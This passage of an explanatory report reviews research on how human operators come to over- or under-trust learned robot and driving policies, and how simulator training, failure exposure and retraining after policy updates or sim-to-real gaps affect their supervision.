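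The effect also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of how people and AI cooperate on quiz questions, cites earlier research in which making a model easier to interpret increased overconfidence instead of improving calibration.

An explanation can also change what people do, even if it contains little information. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), online participants followed a robot through a simulated office. The robot led them in a figure of eight around some cubicles before reaching a meeting room. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran left while the robot pointed to an exit on the right.

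| What the robot said | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| Asked whether they would like to follow it | 22% |
| Added "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Added "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Added "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The two exits were equally far away, so even the most persuasive message gave people no good reason to prefer the robot's exit. About 60 people received each spoken message. The silent robot's figure comes from an earlier experiment in the same simulation. The rise from 12% to 25% with the empty explanation was not statistically significant, but the rises to 32% and 44% were. A longer message that described the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded no more people than the short one about the closest exit, and it slowed the evacuation by more than seven seconds.

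The office robot followed a script rather than a learned policy, but the study's results still give trainers a reason to check whether an explanation affects operators' decisions to take over when the explanation is irrelevant to the right choice.

It is less clear how closely reliance follows reported trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people reported their trust in an AI assistant as they worked with its advice. The researchers grouped interactions by trust level and found that over-reliance rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across tasks), while under-reliance fell more consistently (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations come from group averages, which usually correlate more strongly than individual decisions do.

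Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied how drivers reacted when the system failed. The drivers' mental models of the system influenced their reactions, but their trust in it did not. If the same holds for learned policies, lowering an operator's trust score would achieve little unless the operator also learned where to expect a failure.

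### No real danger

Operators can make mistakes safely in a simulator, so they feel much less pressure than they will at work. The evidence on how this affects reliance comes from studies of robots that guide people out of buildings.

In the second experiment in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), 129 people had to escape from a virtual building before a timer ran out. They chose whether to use a guide robot, tried to find the exit and then made the same choice for a second building. Half of the people who had used a robot that wandered around or stopped in the wrong corner chose not to use it again, compared with 3% of those whose robot had gone straight to the exit.

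The researchers had first tried a version in which 106 participants could earn a dollar by finding the exit of a maze quickly. Among those whose robot guide failed, 70% chose it again, although only 40% said they trusted it. Some chose it out of curiosity, and others because they thought a bad guide was better than none. Trainers who rely on small bonuses could mistake such behaviour for overtrust.

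The result was different in a real building. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, filled a hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although half had watched it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the project recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who did not know the true purpose of the research. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. On the way to a conference room, it took some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice. When smoke appeared, the robot pointed volunteers to a back exit instead of the marked doorway they had used to enter. In follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by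 the safe route they knew.

The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. If the 13 people who had seen it fail had each been as likely to abandon it as people in the virtual building were, the chance of all 13 following it would have been about 1 in 8,000. But the settings differed in other ways. For example, people in the virtual experiment had to decide in advance whether to use the robot, and that robot had failed in the same kind of emergency.

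Supervisors could appear more independent in a practice mission than they will be in a crisis. The evidence is indirect, because neither robot had a learned policy and an evacuee has a different job from a supervisor. Robinette, Howard and Wagner point out that an evacuee can only follow or ignore the robot, whereas an operator can take control. Earlier research they cite found that operators usually stopped using the autonomous mode of robots that performed poorly.

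Trainers can make a simulation more demanding without putting anyone at risk. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a study in which doctors examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A researcher playing a nurse then asked for a prescription. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors had to judge the advice while doing other work. Trainers in a control room for factory robots could run a similar exercise, in which a colleague asks the operator for a decision while the policy is making a mistake.

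### Letting trainees see a failure

The remedy with the most behavioural evidence is to let operators experience failures during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this with a warning alone in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation and analysing results from 23 engineering students. During training, all the students learned that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on whether they had noticed.

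All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled most faults correctly, but failed to report two and misdiagnosed the last one.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

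Most students relied on the alarm despite the warning. After it failed to report one fault during the test, they were nearly as alert as the others. A simulator lets operators experience that first failure where it does no harm.

But this lesson did not extend to the false diagnosis at the end, which the two groups were about equally likely to accept. Overall, 74% of the students accepted it. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more when the aid reported nothing. So operators who have seen the car accelerate in the leftmost lane may watch that lane more closely and still overlook a different fault, such as the car failing to yield to merging traffic.

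The 2010 experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether a single false diagnosis at the start of a session would make people less likely to accept another at the end. Overall, 4.5% of the students who had seen the early failure accepted the later one, compared with 20.4% of the others (p < 0.03). However, the results are less encouraging when broken down by the number of correct diagnoses before the final failure.

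| Accepted the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit appears in the shorter session. After 20 correct diagnoses, the difference is one person. The numbers are too small to show whether the effect lasted. Both experiments tested people on the same day as the failures, but an operator might go months between training and the first serious error.

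*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency when several tasks compete for attention, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which includes following a machine's wrong advice and missing problems it does not report. The review found both weaknesses in experts as well as beginners. The spacecraft experiments may be consistent with this, since exposure to failures reduced some errors without eliminating them.

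In the 2010 study, 11 students accepted the final false diagnosis, even though five of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Reichenbach and colleagues suspect that people can keep checking readings without taking in what they see. An operator who did this would look careful in a log of clicks or eye movements.

Trainees also have to recognise failures when they see them. In pilot tests for the virtual maze, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others did not understand that a robot bumping repeatedly into a wall was stuck. A trainer who shows a subtle fault, such as a car leaving too small a gap, may need to replay it and point out what went wrong.

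These results come from aids and robots with scripted failures. The experiments on learned policies cited so far show that seeing a wrong action can lower trust and make people more willing to intervene. None of them compared people who saw failures with people who were warned about them and then measured take-overs during continuous work.

### When training makes operators too wary

A drawback of exposing trainees to failures is that their trust can be slow to recover. In the 2010 study, students' trust fell sharply after the early false diagnosis and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure.

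Students in the lower-trust group opened 97% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% in the other group, and took about as long to decide. But the study did not measure how often people rejected a correct diagnosis, which would be the equivalent of a needless take-over.

Someone supervising a moving car may have no time to check its reasoning before deciding whether to take the wheel. An operator who has seen too many crashes could take over in every lane. If the car spends equal time in each lane, that is worse than never taking over, so a course with too many failures could be worse than no course. This is a realistic concern because collisions distracted people from other behaviour in the pilot study by Menkes and colleagues.

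Professionals can be selective about which advice they follow, so overtrust is not inevitable. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical-care doctors in the United States imperfect advice on six difficult cases. Doctors who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. Doctors who received less prescriptive advice, which withheld the machine's recommendation, chose the best treatment less often (42.9%).

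The doctors knew enough medicine to judge a treatment themselves. Operators of a factory robot may know their task similarly well, and if so, they mainly need to learn where the policy departs from good practice. Lay participants in a laboratory game usually lack such knowledge, which could make them depend more on the machine than professionals would.

### What other remedies have behind them

Telling operators how often each failure occurs should help with both overtrust and undertrust. Suppose an error is 15 times as bad as a take-over, so that taking over is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 6.7%. In the practice session described earlier, which put the car in the leftmost lane a quarter of the time, the car made errors on 8.75% of stretches, compared with 5.3% in ordinary traffic. An operator who judged the car by the session's overall rate would take over everywhere, while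 one who knew the ordinary rate for each lane would take over only in the leftmost one.

Telling people how accurate a policy is may not outweigh what they have seen it do. Ventura and colleagues cite controlled studies in which observed accuracy often influenced people's reliance and trust more than stated accuracy. In user studies for *xSRL* (2024), a system for explaining how safely a reinforcement-learning agent behaves, participants watched videos of one failure and two successes. A viewer who took those clips as a representative sample would expect the agent to fail a third of the time.

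Training could avoid this by showing the failure in full, then a screen of 100 small clips in which only the true proportion fail, so the operator can see how often failures happen without watching every run. This seems sensible, but none of the studies here tested it. The experiments on failure exposure tested only the effect of seeing failures, at rates much higher than many real systems would have.

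Research on AI advice supports asking operators to commit to an answer before they see what the machine does. Ventura and colleagues and *AI, Take the Wheel* both cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing functions. According to Ventura and colleagues, requiring people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, even when the AI also gave an explanation.

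Operators asked to predict a policy's action can answer "brake" because they would brake themselves, without having thought about the policy. An instructor could ask what the car should do and then what it will do. If an operator gives the same answer to both questions in every scene, including those in the leftmost lane, they are assuming the policy will do what it should. Lee and colleagues tested closed-loop lessons on learned policies and found that combining prediction with correction and extra teaching can improve later predictions. Whether this also reduces over-reliance is an open question.

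Some evidence also supports telling operators about the policy's weak spots. In the skin-lesion experiment, one introduction showed people that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. This was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. The match did not steadily improve as people judged the 15 cases, but they never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

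The warning in the spacecraft training was only that the aid might fail, while this introduction demonstrated a particular weakness. An instructor could tell operators something equally specific, such as "In the leftmost lane the car often accelerates towards slower traffic", and then show them a run where it happens. No experiment described here gave operators such a statement about a learned policy and then measured their take-overs. The narrow effect of failure training also suggests that a list of known faults could make operators less watchful for other faults.

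To guard against overtrust, a pass/fail test for operators has to check whether they notice when the machine is wrong. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted people to their experiment only if they passed a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults without the diagnostic aid. That test did not check whether they would notice the aid's errors, and nine of the 44 students who had not yet seen the aid fail accepted its false diagnosis.

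The take-over test described earlier would check this if it includes failures the operator does not expect. There is little evidence that failing such a test by itself reduces overtrust, and passing could make an operator more confident about situations the test left out. A pass certificate should therefore list the situations the test covered.

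## Whether the lessons hold for the real system

An operator who passes every test in the simulator can still be wrong about how the car behaves on the road. Suppose the operator has correctly learned that the car accelerates in the leftmost lane and brakes for slower traffic in the other three. This lesson could become false in three ways.

The real world may differ from the simulator. The policy responds to what its sensors report, so if heavy rain makes them place the car one lane too far to the left, the car will accelerate in the second lane from the left, where the operator trusts it. The policy may also encounter situations it wasn't trained on. On a five-lane highway, the operator can't tell whether the fault will appear in the leftmost lane or in the fourth lane from the right, where it was before. Finally, engineers may retrain the policy, which could remove the fault or move it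 to another lane. More practice with the old policy in the old simulator would not reveal any of these changes.

### When the real world differs from the simulator

*From Novice to Skilled* (2023) describes a reinforcement-learning assistant that helps people fly drones. Engineers trained it entirely in simulation, and it worked on a real drone in a user study. The assistant only sets target velocities, which the flight controller carries out, so small errors in the simulated physics matter less. But in an outdoor demonstration without GPS, poor position estimates made the controller respond late, and the assistant performed worse. A pilot who had used the assistant only in simulation would have had no reason to expect this.

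Engineers often check a simulator by comparing success rates in simulation and reality, but these can match even when the robot behaves differently. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot that had to put a bowl and a spoon on a table succeeded in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot placed the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed several attempts. An operator trained in this simulator would expect the robot to fumble and recover. If the real robot then fumbled, the operator might wait for it to recover, even though no one had seen it do so.

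A simulator can also give the wrong idea of what makes a policy fail. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot on nine tabletop tasks. The five policies it tests are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the wording of the instruction, the layout or the objects, and measured how much each change hurt a policy:

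sensitivity = (S_best − S) ÷ (S_best − S_worst)

Here S is the success rate under one kind of change, and S_best and S_worst are the policy's highest and lowest rates across all the kinds tested. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time with new lighting, 60% with a new layout and 40% with unfamiliar objects, the sensitivities are 0, 0.5 and 1. The averages for the five policies were:

| | Appearance | Wording | Layout | Unfamiliar objects |
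|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM simulator | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena simulator | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER simulator | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested |

Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most in the real-world tests, but an operator who practised in VLA-Arena would learn to worry much less about them than about a rearranged table, and one who practised in SIMPLER would never see them. The real-world figures are rough because they come from only five runs for each policy, task and kind of change. The policies also learned from demonstrations, so the numbers may not apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

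Briefly training the policies on data from the simulator made REALM's results match real performance better, raising the average rank correlation between the two from 0.70 to 0.88. This may help engineers choose between policies, but unless they also deploy the adjusted policy, operators would be practising with a different policy from the one they will supervise.

Small errors in a simulator matter most near the break-even point for taking over. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies ranked in much the same order in a neural-network simulator trained on real recordings as they did in reality, but their simulated scores were slightly too high. Suppose a car fails in 12% of real encounters with merging traffic and 8% of simulated ones. With a break-even point of 10%, the operator would learn to leave the car in control when they should take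 over.

More simulated runs don't necessarily make an estimate of real performance more precise. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few matched pairs of real and simulated runs. When the simulated results in those pairs poorly predicted the real ones, adding simulated runs did not improve the estimate's precision.

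Trainers therefore need to check their lessons against some real runs. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), an evaluator who had not seen the simulator's results tested four versions of a grasping policy in 250 real runs, and the real results closely matched the simulated ones. A trainer could take a similar precaution by having operators write down their predictions for a small set of real drives before anyone runs them.

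### States the policy would not normally reach

A well-trained policy may follow nearly the same route every time, so even thousands of recordings can leave out most of the states it might reach. Frost and colleagues tried to cover more of them in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* by using clips that start from unusual states.

The program runs the policy as usual and pauses it at a random moment. A second, exploratory policy then takes control for a fixed number of steps and steers the agent somewhere it would not normally go. The program hands control back to the original policy and records what it does from there. On the highway, the exploratory policy might steer the car into the leftmost lane behind a lorry, and the clip would show what the car does next.

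A state that the agent reached by valid moves is certain to be possible in the simulator, while a scene that an engineer sets up directly may not be. Frost and colleagues aim to cover all reachable states evenly because nobody knows in advance which ones the policy will encounter in use. A trainer who knows more about the conditions of use could favour the likely states.

The researchers tested these clips in the earlier room-change experiment, where one group watched random runs and another watched critical states, chosen here for their low entropy. A third group of ten watched the new clips, which started from a variety of places. The agent usually failed when it started in the room used in the test. Participants had to pick which of three videos showed what it did there. One wrong video showed a policy that always succeeded, and the other showed a visibly different failure.

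| Clips watched | Chose the right video | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with low-entropy states | 15% | 64% |
| Clips from unusual states | 36% | 69% |

In the video task, participants chose correctly 36% of the time with the new clips. This was significantly better than with the other two kinds (p < 0.05), but barely above the 33% expected from random guessing. Frost and colleagues noticed that participants often assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. The new clips seem to have removed this false expectation without teaching people what the agent would do.

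In the success-or-failure task, which had 17 to 21 people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant. Each of the two policies in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who answered "fail" every time would have scored 75%, more than any group.

The exploratory policy was also unrealistically good. The researchers programmed it by hand to pick any reachable square and walk there, which is easy in a grid world. An exploratory policy for a highway would have to learn how to reach unusual situations, and might miss some.

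Even perfect exploration covers only what the simulator contains. If one icy patch makes the car slide into an odd position, these clips could show how it drives from that position, but they would not predict the slide. If the whole road is icy, every movement has different results than on a dry road, and Frost and colleagues expect their method to help little. For a scene that the simulator cannot produce, such as roadworks that send cars onto the opposite carriageway, the clips are informative only if the policy's network treats the scene much like a familiar one.

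### When engineers update the policy

Retraining can turn a good operator into a bad one. Suppose an update lowers the chance of an error in the leftmost lane from 0.2 to 0.05 but raises it from 0.05 to 0.2 in the rightmost lane. The car still spends equal time in all four lanes, so its average error rate stays at 0.0875. With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a take-over, the costs become:

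| When the operator takes over | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the leftmost lane | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| Never | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Only in the rightmost lane | 1.000 | 0.625 |

The trained operator now does worse than someone who never intervenes, and the average error rate would not show this.

Such side effects are plausible because a neural network uses the same weights for many states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that each training step can change the network's outputs for states outside the training batch. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that, in a typical set-up for Atari games, the preferred action changed in a large fraction of states within a few updates. Both papers study changes during training, so they don't show how much two released versions of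 a policy would differ. But engineers who retrain a car on leftmost-lane driving can't assume that its behaviour elsewhere will stay the same.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested how well people can judge whether an update has improved a policy in *Assessing Policy Updates*. They recruited 308 people online and analysed results from 280. In a grid world, an agent gained or lost points by collecting coloured balls, and lost points for entering lava and for each step. Participants watched it play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The system then replaced the agent's policy with the one that agreed best with these corrections, out of a small set trained in advance. This happened five times.

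The researchers compared four ways of presenting an update. The control group of 69 only read that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update automatically. Everyone else watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The comparison used the board they had just corrected for 62 people, a random board for 76, and the board where the two policies' scores differed most (a "salient contrast") for 73.

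The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy scored better on average across 18 boards. People who saw the salient contrast made significantly more correct choices than each of the other groups. The advantage over people who saw the corrected board was largest when the update did not improve the agent:

| | Corrected board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Judged updates that did not help correctly, across all boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
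| Judged helpful updates correctly, on the corrected board only | 89.8% | 77.7% |

Solomon and colleagues attribute the 42% to people's tendency to assume that feedback improves an agent, although they had told participants that updates could also make it worse. Misleading evidence may also have contributed. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved it across all boards. At least 9% of updates, or about a quarter of those that did not help overall, must have improved the score on the corrected board. Someone who accepted one of these may have been judging sensibly from an unrepresentative example. An operator who sees the new car handle the crash that prompted the update is in the same position.

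The study also gives some evidence that the salient contrast improved trust calibration. At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. Among people who had seen the salient contrast, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. The salient-contrast group also chose the agent most often, but not significantly more often than the group that had seen the corrected board (p = 0.068).

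Unlike operators, these participants had given the corrections themselves and so had a reason to expect improvement. A driving update could also affect many more situations than one board can represent. In the invented update above, the greatest contrast might be a scene where the new car brakes in the leftmost lane, and an operator who saw only that scene would think the update had brought only improvements. A trainer should show both the biggest improvement and the biggest deterioration, and say how often each kind of scene occurs.

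### Building the simulator from real records

Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by rebuilding scenes from recordings of the real system. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that carefully reconstructing a two-armed robot's workspace gave simulated scores with an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 17.5 for a standard open-source method.

Recordings also contain people, whose behavior is harder to reconstruct. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, a vehicle behind it that only repeats its recorded movements will drive through it. The simulator therefore needs a model of how the other driver would have reacted.

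*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addresses the same problem for coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software at a user's request. It replays a user's recorded session with a different agent. The user's recorded replies may not fit what the new agent does, so a language model plays the user. The model works from a list of what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them and what led them to raise each request. For example, it complains about an early change to the code only if the new agent also makes one.

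In the user study, 16 people provided their own sessions and read replays with three agents. They predicted how the agents would rank before reading the replays. Afterwards, 14 changed their rankings, and 15 agreed that they had learned something new about the agents. These results are self-reported, and the researchers did not check whether the new rankings were more accurate or led to better work later.

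The simulated user only partly resembled the participants it imitated. They marked 49% of its replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that it asked for things and reacted as they would, though three found that it kept insisting on something when they would have let it go.

Kim and colleagues also ran the program on 89 other sessions. A language model rated how closely each simulated reply resembled the real one, and its ratings averaged 53 out of 100. The average fell to 45 when the simulated user had to write three replies in a row. In another test, the agents could depart from the recordings, and in 52% of replays the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

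However, the simulator did respond to differences between agents. The researchers told one agent to avoid actions that the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. The agent that avoided them did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, after adjusting for how many messages the user had to send. None of the three other simulators reliably distinguished the two agents.

The most common lesson, which 12 of the 16 participants reported, was that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. But each replay contained at most three replies from the simulated user, and the agents worked without network access or installed software packages, on files that the researchers had recovered from the recording. The lesson may be true of these short replays but not of a full session.

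For a driving simulator, recorded trips could supply real traffic and show how often each situation occurs, but they provide little information about situations that never came up. Kim and colleagues' simulated user doesn't react to anything for which the recording holds no evidence. A simulated driver with the same limitation might ignore a manoeuvre that the car in the recording never made. Operators therefore need to know which parts of a replay were recorded and which were generated by a model.

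### From the simulator to live supervision

No published experiment appears to have trained people in a simulator to supervise a learned policy and then measured how well they supervised it in live use. The closest evidence comes from automated driving, where the lessons mainly taught drivers how to take control when the car alerts them.

Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2019), in *On-Road Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Training*, trained 60 people who had no experience of automated cars. Participants learned from a video in the car, an augmented-reality program or a virtual-reality simulator, and then took a test drive on public roads. The results suggest that both augmented and virtual reality can help people learn about the system and react faster to take-over requests.

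This is encouraging for practical skills such as finding the right button and taking the wheel promptly. But the car had no learned policy. A hidden human drove it during the "automated" stretches because the law did not allow a real automated car in the test. The car also signaled when participants should take over, so they never had to predict where it would fail.

Faster reactions may not make driving safer either. Sportillo (2019), in *Get Ready for Automated Driving with Mixed Reality*, describes an earlier study with a simulated test drive. When the car gave ten seconds' notice, people who had practised in a simulator reacted faster than people who had read a manual. But when they had to avoid a stationary car, the groups did not differ significantly in how close they came to a collision.

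The practice in that study may also have misled drivers. Every take-over involved an obstacle and an evasive manoeuvre, and Sportillo suspected that drivers came to think they would have to take over only in emergencies. In the road study's training, drivers instead practised taking over for roadworks and at the end of the automated zone.

Most other studies test people only in a simulator. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) compares no training with training by video or by one of two kinds of virtual reality, but every participant took the test drive in a simulator. *The real T(h)OR* (2019), which reports a take-over experiment on a test track, notes that most results on take-over requests come only from simulated driving.

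An experiment on learned policies could compare trained operators with people who only watched ordinary driving, as suggested earlier. Both groups would supervise the real system, with a safety driver ready to step in. Until someone runs such a test, employers should treat a new operator's first shifts as part of the training and compare the operator's predictions with what the policy does.

### When operators need retraining

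The following triggers are advice based on the evidence above, not an established standard. They cover changes that make old lessons false, while delayed retention tests measure whether operators have forgotten the lessons.

Operators should be retrained after a policy update unless engineers can show that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed. Engineers can check this by running the old and new policies from the same starting states and looking for differences. If they find none in 300 randomly chosen scenes of one kind, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such scenes have changed. If they find differences, operators should see the two policies side by side and then predict what the new one will do in fresh scenes. Some of these should be scenes where the policies differ, because an operator who still expects the old policy will get exactly those wrong. Operators should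 pass this test before the new policy goes into use.

Operators can need retraining for a new operating area even if the policy stays the same. In Britain, traffic keeps to the left, so slow vehicles normally use the leftmost lane. Suppose a company moves the car to Britain, and its share of time in that lane rises from 2% to 60%. At the original error rates, expected errors per 100 stretches would rise from 5.3 to 14. The policy might also behave differently because it never trained on such traffic. New weather, road layouts or sensors also count as a new area if the operator's certificate does not cover them.

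Live errors should trigger retraining when operators failed to predict them. A crash in the leftmost lane is bad but consistent with what the operator learned. If the car makes ten errors in 100 stretches in the rightmost lane, where the operator expects about five, the lesson is probably out of date, since chance alone would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. An employer who checks all four lanes every week at this threshold should still expect a false alarm about every nine weeks. The count must also include errors that a take-over prevented, which engineers can estimate by rerunning those scenes. A single serious error of a kind the course never covered is enough reason to act.

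To decide who needs retraining, the trainer can pause a recording just before the error and ask other operators who took the same course what the car will do next. If most of them predict the error, only the operator who missed it needs more practice. If hardly any do, the course is at fault, and all the operators need a new lesson. Before any retraining, engineers should check that the simulator reproduces the error, because otherwise the practice runs would show the car handling the situation it just failed in.
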